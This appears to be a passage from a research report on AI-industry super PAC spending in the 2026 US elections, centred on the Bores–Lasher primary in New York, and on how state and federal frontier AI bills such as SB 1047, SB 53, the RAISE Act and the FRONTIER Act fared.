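A super PAC, Stand For New York, also supported Lasher. Its only donor was Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million to help Lasher.

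Published totals for the AI groups differ because they cover different dates and groups. The earliest total in the table comes from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and the most detailed comes from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles federal filings. A dash means the source gave no figure.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Against Bores | For Bores | For Lasher | Groups counted |
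|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Transformer | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | – | AI super PACs |
| June 4 | Transformer (tracker) | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | – | Four AI super PACs |
| Mid-June | Newsday | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | – | Leading the Future and groups partly funded by Anthropic; leaves out $3.5 million that Larsen pledged |
| June 23 | NOTUS | About $8 million | About $13 million | $10 million | Leading the Future, Public First and Bloomberg's super PAC |
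| June 24 | West Side Spirit | $8 million | About $11 million | – | Leading the Future and Public First Action |
| June 26 | Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $10 million | All AI super PACs, and Bloomberg |

The later figures are mostly consistent. In July, WYSU reported that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $23 million on the race. Subtracting the $8 million spent against Bores leaves about $15 million in support of him. Adding $3.3 million from Larsen's group and $0.6 million from Dream NYC brings the total supporting him to about $19 million, which matches Rogelberg's figure. WYSU also reported that all AI and tech groups together had spent more than $29 million, about $2 million more than the $19 million for Bores and the $8 million against him combined.

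AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. Bloomberg's money brought the total spent against Bores or for Lasher to $18 million, almost equal to the $19 million spent for Bores. The candidates' own campaigns had raised much less by June 3, with $3.7 million for Bores and $2.6 million for Lasher.

By early March, Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, had outspent his supporters by more than three to one. His supporters had spent more by June 4, but about 70 percent of their total spending appeared in filings after that date, when some voters had probably already made up their minds.

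### What the polls show

In March, each AI camp gave Transformer a poll favorable to its side. Public First's poll showed Bores in first place with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's showed him at 11 percent, far behind Schlossberg. The table gives the share for each of the top three finishers.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, late February | 11% | 6% | 23% |
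| Public First, late February | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| GQR, February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Honan Strategy Group, April 16–22 | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Tavern Research, May 11–15 | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% |

Bores's allies believe the attack made him a serious contender. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he credited the backlash with taking Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Even Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the group attacking Bores was secretly working with him.

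The attack almost certainly made Bores better known, but the polls are only weak evidence that it won him votes. He was still at 9 percent in one early February poll, after Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million against him. Comparing polls by the same firm avoids some of the differences in method. Bores rose 15 points between GQR's two polls, while Lasher rose 12. In Hart's polls, Bores rose two points and Lasher rose six. Lasher therefore gained about as much as Bores, though no AI group had attacked him. Some of Bores's increase must have come from his own campaign and the ads supporting him.

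The polling shows no clear benefit to Bores from his supporters' late spending either. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* had Lasher ahead by two points in mid-May, with 32 percent of voters undecided. Lasher won by about four points, even though Bores's supporters did most of their spending between the poll and the election. The poll's 4.8-point margin of error could easily hide a modest effect, and Bloomberg was spending on the other side.

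### Why Lasher won

With a margin this small, the attack ads could have decided the race. If Bores lost by 4,000 votes, for example, Leading the Future needed to move only 2,000 of his supporters to Lasher, or one for every $4,000 it spent. Campaigns also persuade the most people in primaries, and these candidates agreed on most issues. But Bloomberg's $10 million could have decided the race in the same way, by winning over one Bores supporter for every $5,000.

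Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul, and all three endorsed him. Nadler did so on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Nadler's endorsement did not immediately put Lasher ahead in the polls, but he was well ahead in prediction markets by early March, when Leading the Future had spent only about a quarter of its eventual total.

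Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, his home area, and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, where Bores had his base. Older voters may help explain this. A poll for AARP (2026) in late May found Lasher ahead by 32 percent to 21 among Democrats aged 50 and over, 49 percent of whom chose threats to democracy as the issue that mattered most to their vote. AI was not an option, so the poll did not measure how many voters put it first, but Rogelberg cited national research by Blue Rose Research that ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues.

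Bores would probably have lost by more if neither AI camp had spent anything, because he would have been less well known and would still have faced a rival backed by Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. He might have won if his allies had spent $19 million and Leading the Future had spent nothing, but much of the allies' money was a response to Leading the Future's attack. Public First's political committee formed to counter Leading the Future, and Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". By prompting that response, the attack may even have helped Bores overall.

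NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. That is a generous way to count victories, because a group that only opposes one candidate can claim a victory if any other candidate wins. In a race between four equally strong candidates, the one it opposed would lose three times out of four even if the group spent nothing.

Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result. The group may also have seen little to celebrate in Lasher's victory.

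### What the industry gained

Lasher's record suggests that he will vote on AI much as Bores would have. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, according to Axios, supports a moratorium on building data centers. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy disagreement with Lasher, he couldn't. Before the vote, Carson told Newsday, "We win either way." Rogelberg reported that after winning, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies and pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. Lasher won the general election in November with about 77 percent of the vote and takes office in January 2027.

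The industry did keep a specialist out of Congress. In February, Bores published an eight-point federal plan that would have applied the RAISE Act's original testing and reporting requirements nationwide and taxed large AI companies to fund an "AI dividend". Lasher may vote for such measures but seems less likely to write them, since his campaign focused on housing, affordability and reviving the Democratic Party. Even so, the researcher Molly White told WYSU that one fairly junior member was unlikely to have much impact on AI legislation in the next couple of years.

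The effect on other lawmakers could matter more. Leading the Future attacked Bores, the law's lead author, but not Lasher, a co-sponsor. A cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to support an AI bill but risky to lead one. That could reduce the number of bills without changing anyone's vote. Before the primary, Transformer predicted that a loss for Bores would make other Democrats more fearful of AI regulation.

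On the other hand, Bores's allies showed that they would defend a lawmaker the industry attacked. Carson told NOTUS that he did not want candidates to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep". If lawmakers can rely on such help, industry spending should deter them less. But Bores lost despite receiving more than two dollars of support for every dollar spent against him, and few state legislators could expect that much. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left between them, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Public First Action may have had more to give them, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill could not count on it.

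Axios saw early signs that lawmakers were not backing down. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had kept promoting an AI transparency bill after the White House pressured him to drop it. He won his race for the state Senate on the same day Bores lost, and said he would continue working on AI. But Fiefia was already a committed supporter, so a better test would be whether legislators with only a mild interest in AI become less willing to be lead sponsors of AI bills in 2027, especially if they expect a competitive primary.

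## AI super PACs across the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). More than a quarter of that money went to the fight over Alex Bores, and most of the total went to primaries. The largest acceleration-aligned network then shifted to mostly safe seats. It spent heavily on only one close general election, and lost. Safety-aligned groups claimed victory in November, but the Democratic landslide explains the close results better than either side's spending does.

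### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission, a structure copied from Fairshake.

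By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Announcing the total can itself be useful, because a fund deters only the lawmakers who know about it. But much of the money never reached congressional campaigns. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Overhead, state races and nonprofit advertising may account for some of the gap, and at least one large donation fell through.

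Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, Sledge reports. Brad Carson, who runs the network, has said that employees of OpenAI, Google and X also gave to its nonprofit, Public First Action, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted.

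Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that the nonprofit use the money to educate the public about AI policy and not to influence elections. The condition restricts less than it appears to, because the nonprofit has other money. If it had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on public education, for example, it could use Anthropic's gift for that work and send the $10 million to its super PACs without breaking the condition. Anthropic's gift may have made it easier for the nonprofit to fund Jobs and Democracy PAC that spring, but the nonprofit's other fundraising could also have paid for that. Outsiders can't check whether the gift helped, because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

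Two smaller safety-aligned groups joined later. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending against Republicans in close races. On the other side, Building the Future, a super PAC with ties to Leading the Future, promoted data centers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, another group that favors deregulation, had pledged about $100 million.

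Meta mostly stayed out of this contest over Congress and set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The $79 million total excludes state races, though states had passed most of the AI laws the two camps were fighting over. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) described groups from both camps trying to influence those races. Leading the Future, for example, funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida.

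### What each camp says it wants

Leading the Future's argument for one national framework has some merit, because a company that offers the same model everywhere must either meet the strictest state's rules or maintain different versions. It is a weaker argument for overriding state laws immediately, because Congress had not agreed on a framework to replace them.

Anthropic said Public First Action opposes attempts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", WYSU reported. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation received "vast resources". The two camps' positions are closer than their ads suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, and they disagree mainly over when federal law should override state law.

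Critics say safety-aligned money also serves a company's interest. Molly White told WYSU that the fight mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sells itself as the more careful company, so a law requiring safety work it already does would cost it less than a competitor starting from scratch. Philip Morris had a similar reason to support federal tobacco regulation when its smaller rivals did not.

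Public First's defenders can reply that frontier AI rules would also apply to Anthropic, because it makes some of the most capable models. Such laws mostly don't cover small companies, which suffer most when regulation protects a market leader. The donations from OpenAI and Google employees, who have no obvious commercial reason to help Anthropic, are better evidence against the charge. But the donations don't show that Anthropic ignores its own commercial interests, and a company can believe in a rule that also helps it.

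Anthropic's motives affect how long supporters of AI safety regulation can count on its money, though not whether that money wins elections. If a future rule cost Anthropic more than its competitors, the company would have a reason to stop giving, and the rule's supporters might lose their largest known donor just when they needed to defend the rule.

### The primaries

Leading the Future's first results came in Texas's Republican House primaries in March, where American Mission spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann. Both avoided a runoff by winning more than half the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded from this that their races "were never close".

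As with Fairshake's safe races, though, the margin already includes any effect of the ads. If Gober would have won 46 percent of the vote without help, for example, the money could have spared him a runoff. But he would still have been the favorite in that runoff, so the money would have changed the winner only if he would have lost it.

The ads again had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune reported that one called Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", and came closest to mentioning AI when it referred to technology investment that would help Texas "defeat China". A Republican who wins after such a campaign may be grateful to the group that paid for it but has no reason to think voters want light regulation of AI.

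Both camps had a success in North Carolina that month. Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, won her House primary by five points after American Mission spent $509,067 to help her. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress, won her primary in another district with support from safety-aligned groups, which spent more than $1 million on her over the whole election cycle (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). As an incumbent, she also had advantages unrelated to AI.

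Leading the Future had mixed results in Illinois. The candidate it supported in the 8th district won, but the one it supported in the 2nd, Jesse Jackson Jr., lost. Jackson, a former congressman, had gone to prison for spending campaign money on himself, so his defeat is weak evidence of how well the ads worked. Donna Miller's win in the 2nd was also a success for the crypto super PAC Fairshake, which had opposed another of her rivals.

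By late June, acceleration-aligned groups had spent $22 million and safety-aligned groups nearly $28 million, according to Transformer figures that Rogelberg cited. More than half of the safety camp's money had gone to support Bores. Sledge later calculated that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly in competitive races. Research on persuasion suggests their money had the best chance of working there. But $21.3 million of that total went to the fight over Bores, where each camp was partly paying to offset the other's spending.

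### Donors withdraw and spending moves to safe seats

AI super PACs spent $79 million in total, about 70 percent of it by mid-August. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED tally cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future and Building the Future together spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race, which turned out to be close, so WIRED's use of "safe seats" is unclear. Either most of the other money went to safe seats and WIRED was counting seats rather than dollars, or it treated South Carolina as safe, which would be understandable because Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

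Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Fear of embarrassing an ally could keep a group out of close races, but a group that wants access would also choose safe incumbents. In the autumn, Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. This makes more sense as an attempt to stay on good terms with a lawmaker who did not need its help to win than as a reward for agreeing with the network.

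Money was also becoming harder to raise. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July through September. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, regretted giving to the network, according to an adviser. Hashim and Irwin argue that the network had made the same mistake as Fairshake, attracting donors from both parties and then offending some of them with partisan spending. Rouhandeh's figures, which fit that account fairly well, show that acceleration-aligned groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October.

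Transformer's reporting seems to have contributed to the anger among OpenAI's staff, so Hashim and Irwin were not entirely detached, but the missing donations are a matter of public record. Oil and tobacco executives seldom had to worry about employees objecting to political donations, but AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work at a competitor. This gives those researchers unusual power over what their bosses fund.

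Carson took some of the credit for OpenAI's growing distance from Leading the Future. In an article that Encode posted, he called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it showed how much money the safety movement could raise. The fight in Manhattan drew a lot of attention to OpenAI's connection with the network. Public First's campaign may have contributed to Brockman's decision, but the staff backlash explains it more directly.

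### Close races in November

The table covers five close general elections from Sataua's tally. Amounts are for the whole election cycle, except Buckhout's, which covers only the primary.

| Race | Acceleration-aligned money | Safety-aligned money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.80 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |
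| Florida, 25th district | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Montana, 1st district | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost by 5.8 points |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $0.51 million for Laurie Buckhout (R) | – | Buckhout lost by about 3.3 points |

Only 4 percent of the acceleration-aligned money in these races supported a winner, compared with 24 percent of the safety-aligned money. This is weak evidence about whose ads were better, because South Carolina dominates one total and the safety camp's totals are both small. The candidates' parties explain the results much more simply, since Democrats ran in four of the five races and won all four.

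The result in Florida's 25th district is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that AI money decided races. Public First's Republican arm outspent Leading the Future's Democratic arm there by more than three to one, but the candidate it backed lost. The winner, Moskowitz, was an incumbent Democrat running in an excellent year for his party, so Leading the Future can't claim much credit for his win.

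Sataua's tally shows that Leading the Future also spent money in Florida and Montana, though far less than in South Carolina. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), a widely shared account of the election, wrongly described South Carolina as the only competitive race the group entered.

The $4.8 million spent on ads in South Carolina was probably too little to win Graham the election, even if the ads worked as well as ads usually do. At Sides and colleagues' average of $200 per extra vote, it would have gained her 24,000 votes. She lost by roughly 75,000, assuming about 1.7 million people voted, as in the state's 2022 election for governor.

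The money may have hurt her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, and Andrews won it by 4.4, a swing of about 22 points. The equivalent swing in Ohio's Senate race was about 17 points, even though Sherrod Brown was an unusually strong candidate. A backlash against data center money could explain some of the difference, but so could the two Republicans' strengths and weaknesses.

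### Whether safety-aligned groups won

The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that safety PACs had "won big". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". These claims should be judged by the same standard as Fairshake's 92 percent win rate.

According to Rouhandeh's count, safety-aligned and other AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats by late October. Democrats then won more seats than almost anyone had predicted, including Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so a group that spent against Republicans was bound to finish with a good win record.

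The national swing to Democrats helped the safety groups' record and hurt Fairshake's, since most of Fairshake's money supported Republicans. The two records therefore don show that safety ads work and crypto ads don't. A fair test would compare the Republicans whom safety groups attacked with similar Republicans whom they left alone. The safety camp also lost its most expensive campaign, when Bores was defeated in a primary that the national swing did not affect.

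In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. Wiener had written some of the country's best-known AI safety bills. His opponent, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat, so the landslide could not favor either candidate, as it could in most November races. The race was still a poor test of AI as an issue, because Wiener had represented the city in the legislature for a decade and was at least as well known for his housing laws.

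White divided races into safe and competitive for AI groups as well as crypto groups. She found that the two industries' super PACs won every race in which their candidate was the clear favorite, but most of their money in competitive races supported losing candidates. Combining the two AI camps is a fair way to judge whether money in general won races, but it can't show which camp did better, because one of them had to lose in a race like Bores's.

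The safety camp more clearly changed the balance of money than the election results. Leading the Future's supporters had expected it to face little organized opposition, but by June it was being outspent. Hashim expects this, along with the network's losses, to make members of Congress less afraid of it. That could affect legislation even if safety-aligned ads never swayed a voter. But Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election, enough for two campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

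### What voters thought about AI

Americans became more hostile to AI during 2026, especially to the data centers that run it. Opposition to data centers rose from 49 percent to 61 percent between two Annenberg polls that year, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 percent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent the year before.

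Few people seem to have chosen a candidate for that reason. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports another AP-NORC poll, in which respondents ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

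A voter can dislike AI strongly and still decide on the price of groceries. Hashim reached much the same view, writing that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He and two colleagues had given a similar answer before the election in an article titled *Was this the AI election?*

The ballot measures were the major exception. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures nationwide, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Some measures imposed temporary moratoriums and others outright bans. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, approved financial and operating limits on large data center companies that seek tax breaks.

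Such a lopsided result is good evidence of what voters in those places wanted, but the places were not a random sample, because opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where a project has already angered people. The votes also took place in small communities, where residents could picture the building and its effect on their electricity bills. Tobacco companies had lost similar fights over local smoking rules while doing better in state legislatures.

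Merchant treats the results as a defeat for data centers, AI and technology billionaires together, and politicians may well do the same. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found candidates in both parties doing so. When candidates benefit from attacking an industry in their ads, it will find it harder to support its allies openly, as Graham discovered.

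But nobody in Edgewater was voting on whether AI developers should test their models or report safety incidents. A lawmaker could oppose a local data center, which is popular and easy to explain, and still let companies weaken a frontier AI bill in committee. Most voters would never hear about the changes to the bill, and Chamon and Kaplan's model implies that an industry gets the most for its money on issues voters don't follow.

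## How frontier AI bills fared under pressure, 2024 to 2026

The biggest retreat in frontier AI regulation came before any AI super PAC existed. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in September 2024, and state lawmakers then turned to milder ones that mainly made companies disclose their safety practices. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025, too late to have caused either change. Its money may have helped persuade New York's governor to cut back the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the evidence is weak. Federal proposals grew stricter during 2026 while the network was spending. The three leading bills in Congress in December 2026 would all have left stronger state laws in force.

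### SB 1047 and the turn to transparency

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

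Companies' letters affected the bill's text before the final votes. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and lawmakers made several of them in August. They dropped a planned new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued in its letter that Congress, not the states, should set the rules. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in the US House also opposed it.

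Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in risky settings. That can't be his whole reason, because the law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest models. The later law left out two provisions that companies had attacked, the duty to prevent harm and the shutdown requirement, so these were more likely the obstacle.

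Newsom's ambitions may also have mattered. He could not run for governor again, many people expected him to run for president, and technology companies are major employers and donors in his state. This evidence is circumstantial, and no public record shows a donor threatening him. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, was already funding Fairshake's crypto campaign, so Newsom knew how much technology investors could spend. But nobody had yet set up a comparable fund for AI.

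New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The next month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared RAISE with Wiener's new California bill, SB 53, and a similar proposal in Michigan. All three would have required major developers to publish plans explaining how they assessed and reduced risks. It found that state bills had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Lawmakers had therefore lowered their demands before Leading the Future existed, in response to the veto of SB 1047.

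### The Senate's vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass by simple majority but exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get around this restriction, the Senate Commerce Committee made complying with the moratorium a condition for states to receive federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

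Technology companies and investors lobbied for the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote letters against it, and child safety groups campaigned to keep state protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, and then abandoned the deal. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

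The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz's side was still negotiating the day before the vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail. The letters are good evidence that Republican officials in the states were resisting. They also gave Republican senators a reason to oppose the provision regardless of their views on AI risk, because Congress was taking power from their own states.

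Leading the Future launched eight weeks later. If the two events are connected, the defeat more likely encouraged investors to create the network than the reverse.

### SB 53, RAISE and the executive order

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, about five weeks after Leading the Future launched. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

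Companies' positions had changed since SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules through federal or European commitments. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had commissioned a report from AI experts, and its recommendations gave him a basis for a narrower law. He signed SB 53 despite the new network's money, but lawmakers had already removed most of what the industry disliked in SB 1047.

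Congress rejected preemption again that winter, when supporters tried to add it to the annual defense bill. Transformer called the second failure a sign that the industry was "fighting a losing battle". By then, Leading the Future had been arguing for a single national framework for months.

In an executive order on December 11, President Trump created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome rules. An executive order can't void a state law, so SB 53 remained in force.

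Election money is not needed to explain the order. In July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched, Trump's AI plan called for steering federal money away from states with restrictive AI laws. His adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, had also argued for overriding those laws. Donations from AI executives may have kept Trump friendly to the industry, but they did not need to change his position.

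New York's outcome is harder to explain because governors there often agree to sign a bill only if the legislature promises to amend it. On the day of Trump's order, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the RAISE Act's entire text with SB 53's wording. She signed a compromise later that month. The amended law dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, limited most duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office to oversee developers.

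The timing is consistent with deterrence. Leading the Future announced its attack on Alex Bores, the law's lead author, on November 17, less than four weeks before Hochul's proposal became public, and Hochul faced reelection in 2026. But industry groups had been lobbying her since June, Trump was threatening states that regulated AI, and Hochul could draw on the text of California's SB 53, which leading companies had already accepted. She said a shared standard with California was an advantage. No public evidence shows that the network threatened her, and she would probably have sought some changes even if it had not been involved.

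### From a light-touch framework to the FRONTIER Act

In its framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to act on seven priorities, including child safety, creators' rights and preemption of "cumbersome" state AI laws. The law firm Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, described the framework as favoring unified, light-touch regulation. That approach was close to what Leading the Future wanted, but also to what Trump had ordered in December.

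The administration's attitude changed in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the shift was most noticeable among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Leading the Future's donors gave no less money in April than in March, so the new information about what AI could do explains the change better than donations do.

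In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

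The draft borrowed heavily from those laws. Like California's, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, which made it broader than the state definitions. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

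State action seems to have prompted the draft. It appeared shortly after Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, a similar transparency law, and IAPP's *A view from DC* called the timing "probably not a coincidence". Each new state law gave companies another reason to want a federal one. Scott Peters of California, one of the draft's Democratic supporters, had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, so he preferred federal rules before any AI super PAC existed.

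Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to give a licensed private verifier continuing access to their records and risk assessments.

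The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. Developers could challenge the order in court.

In some ways this was much stronger than the state laws. Violating the disclosure rules could cost a company $1 million a day, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. But verifiers would judge a company's safety measures by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company could justify a considerable chance of disaster by predicting large enough benefits.

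The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers related to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still have regulated how people and businesses used AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws at issue, although all three had already passed and the ban covered only "new" obligations. A company could have used that ambiguity to challenge the three laws in court.

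### Whether one national rulebook is better

A good argument for preemption is that a company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so California's rules in practice affect people in Texas who had no say in them. The worst accidents would also cross state lines. Federal agencies have classified intelligence and technical staff that no state can match, and only the federal government can order a company to withdraw a model nationwide. In an emergency, several states could issue conflicting orders about the same system.

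Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In an article on its policy site, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill and noted that it generally preserved states' power over how AI is deployed and used.

A federal AI law may also need to include preemption to pass. In October 2026 the policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote that there would be "no compromise" unless Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took preemption seriously. If he is right, insisting on state power could preserve frontier AI protections in three states but leave people in the other 47 without them.

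Opponents can accept that a federal law is needed and still ask why it should stop states from doing more. State rules can differ without conflicting. California allows 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The rules would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret. The patchwork was also less varied than its critics implied. New York had moved toward California's text, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) described all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

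Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a story on ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock similarly thought the Great American AI Act's sweeping preemption made it worse than no law, though he considered it the best federal framework yet proposed.

The history of tobacco regulation supports the opponents on one point. Tobacco companies used state preemption to avoid fighting local rules one by one, and a federal override would give AI companies the same advantage. States also serve as a backup if a federal agency fails to act. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules but could not have relied on new state rules on the same subjects.

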